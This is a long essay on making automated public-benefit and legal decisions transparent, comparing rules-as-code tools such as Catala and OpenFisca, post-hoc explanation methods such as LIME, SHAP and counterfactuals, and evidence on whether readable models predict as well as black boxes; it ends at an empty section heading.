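Suppose the region adds an Article 3 that sets a limit of $1,400 for disabled people, without considering disabled pensioners. When a disabled pensioner with an income of $1,450 applies, Catala stops because both exceptions apply. An ordinary program would probably use whichever exception the programmer had put first, and people might not notice that the programmer had decided a legal question. With Catala, somebody has to decide the question openly, and the region can amend the article.

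A conflict that depends on an unusual combination of inputs appears only when somebody tries that combination. The tool in *CUTECat* (2024) therefore generates test cases automatically. It runs the program on one set of inputs, records which conditions determined the path, and looks for inputs that lead to a different path. Catala's *Version 1.1.0* added an editor for test cases and a warning about conflicting definitions with identical conditions.

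Agencies don't have to run Catala itself, because its compiler translates the code into languages they already use. Merigoux and colleagues wrote a mathematical proof, checked by software, that the central step of this translation preserves the program's meaning. The proof doesn't cover every feature of the language, and people still have to read the code to check that the lawyers and programmers understood the law correctly.

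The team tested whether lawyers could check the code against the law with 18 law students in Paris who had never programmed. After a short introduction to Section 121 and a question-and-answer session, seven students said they could certify that the code did exactly what the law required. Only two of the seven noticed that the researchers had reversed one comparison, so the other five were willing to certify code that was wrong. The researchers call the result very encouraging after a two-hour session, and they suspect that French students were unsure about American tax law. Putting the law next to the code makes checking possible, though an agency would still need trained readers and test cases.

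Translating laws into Catala has exposed real mistakes. Researchers encoded all the rules for French family benefits, which come from 27 articles and several executive orders, and compared the results with the state's online simulator. Their test cases revealed no differences. The simulator did not cover children in the care of social services, so the researchers read the code behind it, which was part of a free software library called OpenFisca. They found that OpenFisca applied an income cap to families with one child in France's overseas territories, although an article of the Social Security Code exempts them. They could find this mistake only because the code was public, and OpenFisca's developers corrected it after they reported it.

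A larger project covered housing benefits, which went to more than 5.5 million recipients and cost about 18 billion euros a year, according to *Règles, calcul et politique* (Merigoux, Alauzen and Slimani, 2022). Merigoux's slides list 7,000 lines of code, 50 hours of a lawyer and a programmer working side by side, and another 120 hours of legal research and programming. This time the mistakes were in the law. An executive order gave an amount as 459 euros instead of 59.47 and omitted a table of figures that the calculation needed. The government corrected both in July 2022. Language models can draft some of this code, as *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes, but lawyers would still have to compare it with the text of the law.

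By 2026, Catala had reached government trials. Université Paris-Saclay's *The “Catala” project receives the Scientific Interdisciplinarity Award* (2026) mentions two proofs of concept, one with the family benefits fund, CNAF, and one with the tax authority, DGFiP. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) adds that the tax authority has used Catala to code parts of its tax law. Neither source describes an agency that relies on Catala for all its decisions. Replacing the existing software would be an enormous job because, in 2022, CNAF's programs for its benefits had 6.9 million lines of COBOL, a language from around 1960.

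### OpenFisca

OpenFisca has spread much further. It is written in Python, which many programmers already know, and it treats every quantity in a tax and benefit system as a variable with its own formula. The heating subsidy would look roughly like this:

```
class heating_subsidy_eligible(Variable):
    value_type = bool
    entity = Person
    definition_period = MONTH
    reference = "Heating Subsidy Act, Articles 1 and 2"

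    def formula(person, period, parameters):
        income = person("monthly_income", period)
        pension = person("receives_state_pension", period)
        limits = parameters(period).heating_subsidy
        limit = where(pension, limits.pensioner, limits.general)
        return income <= limit
```

The line with "where" selects the pensioners' limit if the person has a pension and the general limit if not. The amounts are in a separate file, each with the date it takes effect. If the region raises the limit in January, the program still uses the old figure for a December claim. According to OpenFisca's documentation, OpenFisca's trace lists each result with the inputs and dated amounts used to calculate it, so an official can rerun an old case and see which figures applied.

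OpenFisca code cites the law but usually doesn't include the full text beside each line. The programmer also has to write the order of exceptions into the formula, so code covering disabled pensioners could contain an unstated choice between two limits. But OpenFisca can run the same formula for one household or a whole population, which makes it useful for estimating the effects of a reform.

The French National Assembly uses it for this purpose. Its LexImpact team runs a public simulator in which members of parliament can change a tax or benefit and see the effect on typical households and the state budget. According to *From Paris*, the government's estimates can take weeks, which is too slow for budget debates. The simulator also shows side effects, such as a higher social contribution lowering someone's income tax. Other tools help people find out which benefits they can claim. France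 launched one, Mes Aides, in 2014, but merged it into a broader platform in 2020 because of a dispute within the government over who had authority, according to Digital Government Hub's *Project Snapshot* (2022). Interoperable Europe, a European Commission site, also lists a version for Barcelona.

Thirteen Australian federal agencies built 16 prototypes with OpenFisca in 2024 and 2025. GovCMS's *Rules as Code (RaC)* reports that the government's shared website platform now offers the technology for production use. The program for OpenFisca's March 2026 conference in Canberra included a benefit finder from Tokyo and a tool that tells young Australians whether they can join the Air Force Cadets.

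Most of these tools inform people or lawmakers, while a different program makes the official calculation. A claimant can check every line of the simulator, but if the agency's own software contains a mistake, the simulator will only show that the two results differ. *Rules, Computation and Politics. Scrutinizing Unnoticed Programming Choices in French Housing Benefits* explains, for example, that the researchers had no access to Cristal, the program that does the real calculation, so they had to write their own version from the law.

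### Judgment, interpretation and discretion

Critics of rules as code point out that many laws contain vague terms. In the United States, for example, bankruptcy can cancel a student loan only if repaying it would cause "undue hardship", and courts have developed tests for what this means. For *Code-ifying the Law* (2024), Escher, Bilik and colleagues asked 15 teams to turn the relevant part of the statute into an online advice tool. None of the nine teams made up only of computer scientists recognized the phrase as legally ambiguous. Six of them left users to interpret it, two used an unrelated legal definition, and one left it out and told everybody that bankruptcy would not cancel their student loans. The other six teams each paired a computer scientist with a law student. Five of these pairs used the courts' tests but interpreted them strictly to make them definite, and one referred users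 to a lawyer.

The usual reply is that a program should leave such questions to a person. If the heating subsidy also covered people "in serious need", the program could ask an official for that finding, with written reasons, and the trace would show that the official had made it. Another possibility is to show the uncertainty. *Programming Languages and Law* (2022) describes a language called s(LAW) that returns several answers, depending on how somebody resolves an ambiguity or uses their discretion. I'd expect

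 most agencies to prefer the first approach, because an applicant needs a single answer.

The experiment also suggests that even rules that seem clear can be hard to code correctly. The statute covers debts from fraud, family support and student loans, and a correct tool had to advise on each separately. Only two of the 15 tools did so, one from each kind of team. Some of the others ended the questions once a user mentioned child support, so that person would never have learned about relief for a student loan. The participants were students who worked for a few hours, so professionals might do better. In the mixed teams, the law students usually wrote an outline or flowchart and handed it over, much as French agencies do, and half of them took no part in testing. In the one mixed team that succeeded, however, the law student learned how the code worked and both partners kept returning to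 the statute. Catala's developers recommend a similar way of working, although Escher and colleagues did not test Catala.

Programmers also make legal choices without noticing. The study of French housing benefits found that developers were imprecise, simplified rules, or made parts of them invisible. Even dates can involve a choice. One month after January 31 could be the last day of February or the first day of March, and the difference can decide whether a claim is on time. *Formalizing Date Arithmetic and Statically Detecting Ambiguities for the Law* (2024) argues that rounding up or down is itself a legal rule. Catala therefore stops with an error unless the programmer has chosen a direction, and the programmer should justify that choice with a legal source or interpretation. The researchers used this method to correct their housing-benefits program, in which three articles compare a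 person's age with a fixed age.

Supporters reply that programmers already make such choices in existing software, where hardly anyone can see them. When the code is next to the article of law, a lawyer can at least object. The *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023) notes that Section 121 has two possible readings and that the Catala version assumes one of them. Outsiders could identify the assumption because the code was public. Either reading could be programmed.

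The choice matters more if the code becomes official. A presentation to Germany's IT-Planungsrat (2026), which coordinates public-sector IT, sets out the aim of publishing laws as both text and code, so that agencies and companies can use the same code instead of each writing their own. This would prevent many inconsistent translations, but a mistake in the shared code would affect everyone who used it. The legal research project COHUBICOL asks whether putting legal norms into code could change their legal effect, and therefore the protection that law provides. A government that publishes both versions should therefore state which prevails when they differ and let people challenge the code in court.

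A program can narrow an official's discretion even when it leaves the decision to that official. American disability examiners must use the Electronic Claims Analysis Tool, or eCAT, when they first decide a claim. It takes them through the five steps that the regulations require, with set screens and mandatory fields, and produces the official explanation that judges later review. Talbert (2026), in *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules*, objects that the screens also determine which lines of reasoning an examiner can easily follow. In version 9.0, the Social Security Administration changed the software, without amending the regulation, so that examiners could no longer inadvertently base a decision on Rule 204.00, one of its rules for weighing a claimant's health against their age, education and work experience.

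The change may well have prevented mistakes, and an agency can argue that a tool like eCAT only organizes individual decisions and makes them more consistent. But a trace can't show whether that is true, because it lists the steps an examiner took and leaves out the ones the software blocked. A judge who reads the explanation may think the examiner considered an argument irrelevant, when the screens had no place for it. Talbert wants agencies to disclose the logic that determines which steps examiners can take, and to consider public notice and comment before making major changes to it. An agency could also add a field for reasoning that doesn't fit the screens, so that the court would at least see it.

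## Why not explain a black box afterwards?

An agency could buy the most accurate black box on the market and add a second program to explain its results. These after-the-fact explanations don't come from the model's own logic. The approach is attractive because such programs work with almost any model, however complex, and the agency can use them without disclosing the model. The best-known methods are LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations.

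### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which approximates a black box in the neighborhood of a single case. Suppose a black box has refused a claimant. LIME makes thousands of altered copies of her file, perhaps with a different income or household size, and runs the black box on each. Every copy gets a closeness value, which is near 1 if the copy resembles her real file and near 0 if it doesn't. LIME then looks for a short weighted sum that reproduces the black box's results on the copies, by minimizing the total of

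closeness × (black box's result − weighted sum's result)²

The user decides how many inputs the sum may contain, and its weights are the explanation.

LIME can be very useful to developers. One program in the paper sorted online messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94 percent accuracy. LIME revealed that the program relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. The accuracy figure did not show this. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training messages, 99 percent of them in the atheism group. But no short sum will describe a black box well if it behaves irregularly even close to the claimant's case.

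### SHAP

SHAP takes the difference between one person's result and the average result and divides it among the inputs. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) borrows the rule for dividing it, the Shapley value, from game theory.

Suppose a black box estimates the probability of an overpayment from two inputs. The numbers are invented, and a quarter of the office's files belong in each cell:

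| | Reviewed in the past two years | Not reviewed for two years |
|---|---|---|
| Declared income matches the employer's figure | 10% | 10% |
| Declared income is lower than the employer's figure | 20% | 60% |

The average is 25 percent. A claimant with a lower declared income and no recent review gets 60 percent, so SHAP has 35 percentage points to divide. It adds her inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages over the inputs it has not added yet:

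- **Income first.** Files with a lower declared income average 40 percent, so income adds 15 points. The missing review then adds 20.
- **Review first.** Files without a recent review average 35 percent, so the missing review adds 10 points. Income then adds 25.

Averaged over both orders, income contributes 20 points and the missing review contributes 15, and 25 + 20 + 15 = 60. Lundberg and Lee proved that this is the only division that meets three conditions, including that the contributions add up to the model's result. Twenty inputs have more than a million combinations, so software often estimates the values from a sample and assumes that the inputs are independent.

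Every number in this explanation is correct, but the claimant could easily misread it. Suppose the income difference is a mistake and the office checks every file above 30 percent. She might expect a correction to take off 20 points, leaving her at 40 percent, and decide not to bother, but it would take her to 10 percent. SHAP compares her file with the average file, and she needs a comparison with her own corrected file. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes attaching a card to such outputs to help people interpret them, which might prevent this mistake.

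### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the inputs that would have led to a different result, such as "had your income been 200 euros lower, you would have qualified". Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, wanted organizations to provide them for all automated decisions, so that people could understand a decision, contest it, or learn what to change. A program searches for the altered case that minimizes

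λ × (model's result for the altered case − desired result)² + distance from the real case

and raises the constant λ until the result is close enough to the desired one. For the distance, Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by the amount that the input typically varies between people, and adding up the answers. This tends to leave most inputs as they are.

They tried the method on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, admission test score and race. With a simpler distance measure, the search returned impossible values, including a grade average of −1.6. With the recommended measure, it found that a Black student who scored 28 on the test would have had an average prediction if the student had scored 33.5 and been white. The explanations for white students did not mention race, although their predictions came from the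 same network. A counterfactual that changes someone's race is therefore evidence that race affected the result, but race may have affected the result even when the counterfactual leaves it unchanged.

### Rudin's argument

Rudin argues against relying on after-the-fact explanations for high-stakes decisions. Her argument goes roughly like this:

1. An after-the-fact explanation is a second, simpler model that is supposed to reproduce the results of the black box.
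2. If it always matched the black box, nobody would need the black box, because the simpler model could do the job.
3. If the black box is still needed, the explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases.
4. The reader can't tell which cases these are. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90 percent of the time is wrong the other 10 percent, so nobody can rely on it in any particular case.
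5. People should therefore use a readable model from the start, because its explanation is the calculation itself.

If an agency sent 1,000 refusals with explanations of this quality, about 100 people would get a wrong account and might waste months trying to correct the wrong thing. The conclusion also depends on whether a readable model can predict about as well as a black box, which Rudin thinks is usually the case for data in tables. Lundberg and Lee accept part of the argument. They write that "the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself", and offer SHAP for models too complex to serve as their own explanation.

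The claim that explanations must be wrong is too strong, however. It holds for a single simple model meant to imitate the black box for everyone. LIME fits a new weighted sum for each person, and each sum could be accurate near that person even if none could replace the black box. SHAP's contributions can add up exactly, and anyone who can run the model can confirm that a counterfactual is true. But these explanations are accurate partly because they cover so little. The claimant with the 60 percent result had a correct explanation that could have discouraged her from making a worthwhile correction. Rudin separately objects that an explanation can be correct and still leave out too much to be useful.

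An agency could also run the explanation and the black box on the same case and compare the results. That would catch some errors, but matching results don't show that the two used the same inputs. Rudin's example is an analysis of COMPAS by the news organization ProPublica. ProPublica fitted a simple model, with race as one of its inputs, to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Because race is correlated with age and criminal history, such a model could reproduce many of the scores even if COMPAS used only those two.

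### Methods that disagree

Explanation methods often disagree, so it matters which one an agency chooses. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies, 21 of whom had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. One had seen a bankruptcy count toward refusing a loan in one explanation and toward granting it in another. The researchers also compared six methods on four datasets and found frequent disagreement. They showed conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists, who in 86 percent of their responses relied on an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favorite method, or said they did not know what to do, and a caseworker with less training would probably do no better.

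Some disagreement is expected because the methods measure different things. *XALIGN* (2026) treats agreement as useful information. On German credit data, LIME and two versions of SHAP gave similar patterns for loan length and size, but they did not always agree on the direction or size of an effect. An analyst can investigate these conflicts, but a person who has received only one explanation in a letter does not know they exist.

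The same method can also give different explanations after a routine change to the data. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (Hwang, Bell and colleagues, 2025) showed this for SHAP, and *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) tested both SHAP and LIME. Patel trained a model to predict from census records whether people earned more than $50,000. Without changing the model, he then sorted ages into 3, 5 or 10 groups and replaced each person's age with the midpoint of their group. The prediction changed for at most 5.8 percent of the 120 people tested. Yet for 45 to 94 percent of them, depending on the grouping, the prediction stayed the same while SHAP's figure for age changed by more than its random variation would normally explain. When Patel reran the methods on the same data, LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than SHAP.

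Some of the change in the SHAP values was legitimate, because the model had received a different age. The ranking of the inputs hardly changed, and the top three were usually the same. An explanation that lists the most important inputs is therefore more dependable than one that gives each input a precise number.

Other tests from 2026 are mixed:

- In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026), SHAP and LIME each had a violation rate of 6 percent on a test of faithfulness, meaning how well an explanation reflects what the model does, with data on house prices. With data on wine quality, the rates were 26 percent for SHAP and 20 percent for LIME. Both ranked the inputs far better than random explanations did.
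- *Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks* (2026) gives both methods a faithfulness score of 0.79 on one dataset, compared with 0.58 for random explanations. Two kinds of neural network designed to be interpretable scored 0.78 and 0.80, so building in the explanation made little difference there.
- *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) found LIME the most robust of three methods but low in faithfulness, at least with the settings in the test. A common version of SHAP was the least robust. This seems to contradict Patel, though the two tests measured stability differently.

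These results are good enough for a developer who reads hundreds of explanations to find a model's faults, but much less reassuring for a claimant, who gets one explanation and has to decide whether to appeal.

### When the explainer and the affected person want different things

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) argues that the value of such explanations depends on who is explaining to whom. A developer debugging a model wants the most informative explanation. A bank that has refused a loan has no such incentive, because the customer may use the explanation to challenge the refusal. A public agency is supposed to serve its claimants, but when one of them appeals, it has a decision to defend, as the bank does.

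The explainer can influence the explanation without lying. It chooses the method, and when Bordt and colleagues applied four methods to one person's result, different inputs came out as most important. It also chooses which counterfactual to send, and they found more than 100 counterfactuals for each person in a German credit dataset with 20 inputs. For SHAP, it chooses the files used to calculate the average. Suppose the benefits office compares the claimant whose result was 60 percent only with other people whose declared income is too low. The average is now 40 percent, income gets 0 points and the missing review gets 20. The arithmetic is correct, but the explanation no longer shows that income, the one input she could have corrected, affected her result. Explainers can also manipulate explanations this way deliberately.

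A legislature could reduce this freedom by requiring everyone to use the same method, settings and comparison group. That would at least stop an agency from choosing the most convenient explanation in each case. Bordt and colleagues reply that nobody has a principled way to decide which method is correct, and that the explanation would still depend on the choice of model. In one of their experiments, two models agreed on 94 percent of their predictions, but even where they agreed, SHAP could give quite different explanations for each model. They advise that outside examiners who can run a model should ignore its explanations and test it directly, for instance by comparing its results for different groups.

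They expected readable models to be harder to abuse in this way but knew of no research that had tested this. An agency with a readable model also has some choice, since several points cards may predict equally well. But it chooses one before it knows who will apply, and if it publishes that card, a claimant can hold the agency to it.

### What counterfactuals can and can't do

Counterfactuals are the hardest method to dismiss, because people want to know how a different input would have changed their result. Glenn Rodríguez wanted to know what his COMPAS score would have been with one answer corrected. The company could have told him by running the program again, without disclosing any of the weights. Any agency with a black box could offer such reruns, and people should be able to ask for them.

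A counterfactual can also expose an absurd rule. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!* (2026) describes a credit model that rejected an applicant but would have accepted the same person for a slightly larger loan, which would be a good reason to contest the decision.

But the person has to trust whoever runs the program, and learns only about the changes that someone has tried. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that a counterfactual need not reflect how the model works internally, so it may not show whether the agency used a lawful rule. Someone who follows the advice and applies again may also be refused if the agency has since replaced its model. Bordt and colleagues found that fewer than half of the counterfactuals for one credit model also worked for a second model that had reached the same decision.

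Nor are counterfactuals an advantage of black boxes, because a claimant with a points card can work them out for herself.

### Images and free text

Another reply is that there may be no readable model for photographs and letters. Rudin says designers can build some forms of interpretability into image models without losing accuracy, but she accepts that interpretability is much harder to define for these models. Concept bottleneck models are only a partial solution.

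After-the-fact explanations of images also have serious problems. A saliency map highlights the parts of a picture that most affected the result. Rudin shows two nearly identical maps for one photograph of a dog, one explaining why it might be a Siberian husky and the other why it might be a flute. Wachter and colleagues warn that counterfactuals are not yet reliable for images, because changes too small for people to notice can completely change a model's answer.

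For text, LIME did expose the program that relied on "Posting". But *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) points out that an explanation can seem reasonable to a reader without reflecting how the model reached its answer. If a model marks a letter as not urgent and the explanation lists sensible words, a caseworker may have no reason to doubt the explanation. An agency that needs a black box for letters or photographs can use these methods to look for faults, but a person should read the letter before the agency refuses anything.

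### Reasons without inner workings

In *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance*, Coglianese and Lehr (2019) defend black boxes on legal grounds. They distinguish "fishbowl transparency", which lets the public see what the government is doing, from "reasoned transparency", which requires the government to explain why it acted. They argue that American administrative law does not require full transparency of either kind, and that an agency can give adequate reasons even if it cannot describe a model's inner workings in plain language.

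When an agency decides an individual case, the constitutional right to due process requires some statement of reasons and a fair chance to correct errors. Coglianese and Lehr think an agency could probably satisfy this by disclosing:

- what the model predicts and what its training was meant to optimize;
- the data about the person;
- how often the model is wrong on test cases;
- evidence that the software ran correctly.

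Courts may also strike down "arbitrary and capricious" decisions, but they usually defer to agencies on technical matters. When Alaska challenged a forecast that beluga whales in one inlet could die out, a federal court accepted the forecast because scientists had reviewed it and it fitted the observed decline. Coglianese and Lehr point out that courts don't usually examine the thinking of human officials either. Coglianese and Lehr compare a model to a thermometer. An agency can use a thermometer reading to penalize a business for storing food at the wrong temperature if the agency shows that the thermometer is accurate and that staff used it properly.

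This may well be a correct account of the legal minimum in the United States, though people elsewhere may have different rights to an explanation. But the comparison with a thermometer is weak, because a business that doubts a reading can use a second thermometer, while a prisoner has no independent way to measure his own risk of reoffending. The whale forecast is also a weak comparison, because it concerned a population, for which an overall error rate is highly relevant. A claimant needs to know whether the model is wrong about her, and a model that is right 95 percent of the time may still have used another person's wages in her case.

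Rodríguez had his own data, the second item on the list, and the other three items would not have told him whether the wrong answer mattered. A right to have the agency rerun the model with corrected data would largely solve this problem. It would not help someone whose data are correct but who thinks the model gives one factor too much weight.

Not all courts have accepted limited disclosure either. Coglianese and Lehr cite the *Loomis* decision in their favor, but they also discuss a case where teachers in Houston challenged secret performance scores that could get them fired. A federal judge let the due-process claim go to a jury because, without the equations and code, the scores would remain a "mysterious 'black box,' impervious to challenge". Coglianese and Lehr reply that this was only a preliminary ruling and that the school district might still have won by disclosing enough other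 information. Even if they are right, their argument shows only that an agency may be allowed to use a black box, and gives no reason to prefer one to a readable model that works equally well.

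## Does a readable model predict less well?

On tables of meaningful inputs, a readable model usually predicts about as well as a black box or slightly worse, but on some datasets the gap is large. An agency can't know in advance how large the gap will be on its own data, so it needs to try both kinds of model.

### The dispute

Many researchers assume that accuracy requires complexity. Liu and Yu (2026), in *Towards Public Administration Research Based on Interpretable Machine Learning*, write that the best predictive models often rely on complex algorithms, and Brookings' *The tensions between explainable AI and good public policy* makes a similar point about neural networks. This is plausible because a plain weighted sum gives income the same effect for everybody, while a black box can learn that income matters only for people who rent and have recently moved. Babic and Cohen (2023), in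 *Algorithmic Explainability*, accept that a readable model is sometimes less accurate, for example in medicine. They would still rather face that loss openly than rely on after-the-fact explanations, which they call "fool's gold".

Rudin calls it a myth that a model must trade accuracy for readability. Her claim is mainly about cleaned and prepared tables whose inputs mean something by themselves, such as age or the number of late payments. On such data, she writes, neural networks and boosted trees (models that combine many small decision trees) often do no better than logistic regression or a rule list. She also points out that DARPA, the American military research agency, published a chart of this trade-off that was not based on any data.

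Rudin also objects to the usual test, in which researchers run several methods once on a fixed dataset. In practice, analysts can read a model, notice something odd, correct the data and train the model again. She worked this way on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records that included free-text repair tickets and accounts of cables from the 1890s. On fixed data, the methods differed by at most 1 percent. Correcting the data after reading the models improved the predictions much more, and the most accurate models had few inputs.

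Rudin reports that readable models also predicted as well as black boxes in a 2018 credit-scoring competition. The company FICO asked entrants to build a black box that predicted who would fail to repay, and then to explain it. Rudin and her colleagues instead entered an additive model, which won a prize.

### COMPAS and its short rivals

The best-known comparison concerns COMPAS, which dates from the 1990s. According to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, it has separate models for violent and general reoffending. Its questions include whether a person's parents have ever been in jail and how many of the person's friends take illegal drugs. It labels scores of 1 to 4 "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high".

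The CORELS rule list for Broward County, Florida, has three rules and uses only age, sex and earlier offenses. Rudin, who helped develop CORELS, reports that the list and COMPAS have similar rates of false positives and missed cases there.

In 2018, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid compared COMPAS's predictions with those of 400 people recruited online. Each person read 50 short descriptions of real defendants and predicted whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years. According to *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, the participants were right 62 percent of the time and COMPAS 65 percent. Dressel and Farid also found that a simple formula using only age and the number of earlier convictions was about as accurate as COMPAS.

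None of these figures is impressive. *Shapley variable importance cloud for interpretable machine learning* reports that 3,471 of the 7,214 people in the Florida data reoffended within two years. Always predicting "no" would have been right 52 percent of the time, so COMPAS's 137 questions add only about 13 percentage points. The data may also help explain why a short list of factors can predict about as well as COMPAS. Of the people aged 18 to 20, 79 percent reoffended, compared with 47 percent of older people, though only 220 people were in the younger group.

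"Reoffended" in these data means that the police arrested the person again. A prediction of "no" counts as correct if the person commits a burglary and is never caught, and a prediction of "yes" counts as correct if the person is arrested by mistake. If the police patrol some neighborhoods more heavily than others, a model can do well partly by predicting where they make arrests. The comparison shows that a short list predicts arrests about as well as COMPAS, but it doesn't show how well either predicts crime.

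The data also cover only one county. CORELS learned its rules from that county's records, while experts designed COMPAS for use in many places, so the CORELS list had an advantage. The list might do worse elsewhere, though another county could train its own cheaply.

### Why one of the best models is often simple

Rudin has a theory of why results like these should be common. It concerns the Rashomon set, which contains every model that satisfies

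error of the model ≤ error of the best model + ε

where ε is a small margin, such as one percentage point. If many different models predict almost equally well, this set is large and varied, and a large and varied set probably contains at least one simple model.

The set is larger when the data are noisy, meaning that people with the same inputs have different outcomes, as they do in criminal justice and benefits. Imagine that one group makes up 10 percent of a benefits office's files, and 48 percent of the group's files contain an overpayment. A complex model has a rule for the group and predicts "no overpayment", which is wrong for 48 percent of it. A simple model has no such rule and predicts "overpayment", which is wrong for 52 percent. If the two models agree on all other files, the simple one's total error rate is only 0.4 points higher, so it is in the set if the margin is one point.

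The same simplification would cause many more errors if the data had no noise. If none of the group's files contained an overpayment, the complex model would be right about all of them and the simple model wrong about all of them. The simple model's error rate would then be 10 points higher, which would put it far outside the set. We should therefore expect black boxes to do best where the inputs almost determine the answer, as the pixels of a photograph determine whether it shows a dog.

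A limited number of cases has a similar effect, because it makes good models hard to tell apart. The *Shapley variable importance cloud* study generated 350 nearly optimal logistic regressions from six yes-or-no inputs in the Florida data and set aside 721 people for testing. If a model classifies about 65 percent of 721 people correctly, chance alone can move that figure by about 3.5 points in either direction.

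The theory doesn't guarantee that a simple model exists for any particular dataset, or that a program can find one in a reasonable time. Rudin says only that she suspects large Rashomon sets are common.

### Evidence from public policy

*It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) compares the two kinds of model on two public-policy problems. In one, a school wants to find students at risk of failing and can give extra tutoring to a quarter of its students. The data cover 1,044 Portuguese students. In the other, tax assessors in King County, Washington, want to find homes worth at least $645,000 and can inspect a quarter of the 21,613 homes in the data.

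Accuracy in the table is the share of all predictions that were right. Precision is the share of selected students or homes that were actually failing or expensive, and recall is the share of all failing students or expensive homes that the model selected.

| | XGBoost | Logistic regression | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students: accuracy | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Students: precision in the top 25% | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
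| Homes: accuracy | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Homes: precision in the top 25% | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Homes: recall in the top 25% | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.70 |

For the students, logistic regression predicted as well as XGBoost. Some inputs included absences and failures from the year being predicted, which made prediction easier for every model. For the homes, XGBoost was only one percentage point more accurate overall, but its precision was seven points higher than the decision tree's and ten points higher than logistic regression's. Over about 5,400 inspections, a ten-point difference would mean about 540 fewer wasted visits.

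XGBoost's true advantage may be smaller. About a quarter of the homes were worth $645,000 or more, and the assessors inspect a quarter, so precision and recall should be almost equal, because both divide the number of correct selections by nearly the same total. They are almost equal for logistic regression, but XGBoost's precision is 0.85 and its recall is 0.77, which is hard to explain if it selected a quarter of the homes. Measured by recall, its advantage over logistic regression is three points, or about 160 visits.

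Bell and colleagues also questioned the other half of the trade-off, that people understand readable models better. They surveyed 168 people who worked in education and 168 in real estate. Each participant saw one readable model and one black box, and for each tried to predict its result for a student or a home and name its most important input. On average, people did about equally well with both kinds of model, and they found the readable ones more confusing. Many who saw a decision tree assumed that the top question was the most important, even when it was not.

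This is a fair warning that showing people a diagram or formula doesn't ensure they understand it. But the participants spent only about ten minutes on the survey, and all of them, including those with a black box, received a ranking of the inputs by importance. The researchers acknowledge that some also misunderstood the second task. Nobody had to work out how correcting one wrong input would change a result. That is what a claimant most needs to know, and a points card makes it easy to work out.

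Yuwono, Tjondronegoro and colleagues (2025), in *Anticipatory Governance in Data-Constrained Environments*, used a survey of 10,108 people in Pacific island countries to predict how well respondents could use digital financial services. They chose linear regression because it was transparent, and it accounted for 95.9 percent of the variation in the scores. This result is little evidence on whether readable models predict less well, because some of the inputs were components of the score. With those inputs, linear regression was almost certain to fit well, and a black box could have improved on it very little.

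### The benchmarks of 2025 and 2026

The simplest models do less well in benchmarks, which run many methods on many datasets. *XNNTab* (2025) compares methods on seven datasets using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. Logistic regression came within 0.04 of XGBoost on three of them but scored far lower on two others, with 0.48 against 0.94 and 0.36 against 0.97. Decision trees scored 0.84 and 0.93 on those two, so most of the gap came from using logistic regression rather than from using a readable model. On another dataset, the better of the two simple methods scored only 0.45, against 0.64 for XGBoost.

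Explainable boosting machines should do better than plain logistic regression because they can fit curves. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* describes them as comparable in accuracy to XGBoost. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) gave them a harder test in *TabArena*. They examined 1,053 datasets, kept the 51 that represented real prediction tasks and met their other conditions, and ran 16 methods on them. Three of the methods were pretrained tabular models, neural networks trained in advance on other tables. These models use the past cases in a new table to predict the next ones without further training.

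Neural networks and boosted trees filled the top four places once the researchers had combined several versions of each model. TabPFNv2, a pretrained model, performed best on datasets with up to 10,000 training cases. Many agencies have datasets of that size, so this result is the most serious recent challenge to Rudin's claim.

But a place in this ranking doesn't show how much accuracy an agency would lose with a lower-ranked model. TabArena uses Elo ratings, which depend on how often one method beats another. A method that lost every comparison by 0.001 would come last, although no claimant would notice the difference. Erickson and colleagues also didn't try to improve the inputs, and they note that doing so could change the ranking. Rudin expects readable models to gain most from improved inputs, so the benchmark doesn't test that part of her claim.

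*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared only readable methods, on 216 datasets. Explainable boosting machines did consistently well at predicting quantities, as did symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data. No method was reliably best at choosing between two categories, which is the task in most decisions about whom to check. The researchers also could not predict which method would do best from features of the dataset such as its size. An agency that tries only logistic regression before buying a black box may therefore miss a readable model that would have worked.

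Readable models also differ in how much accuracy they give up. Koike found that a model made of a few smooth hills and valleys was about as accurate as ordinary additive models, and that adding more of these shapes improved accuracy but left more to inspect. Pretrained networks may make such models easier to build. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes one called GAMformer, which processes a new table once and produces the curves of an additive model. People can read these curves and check every result against them, though they can't follow how the network produced them.

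### What a small gain means for people

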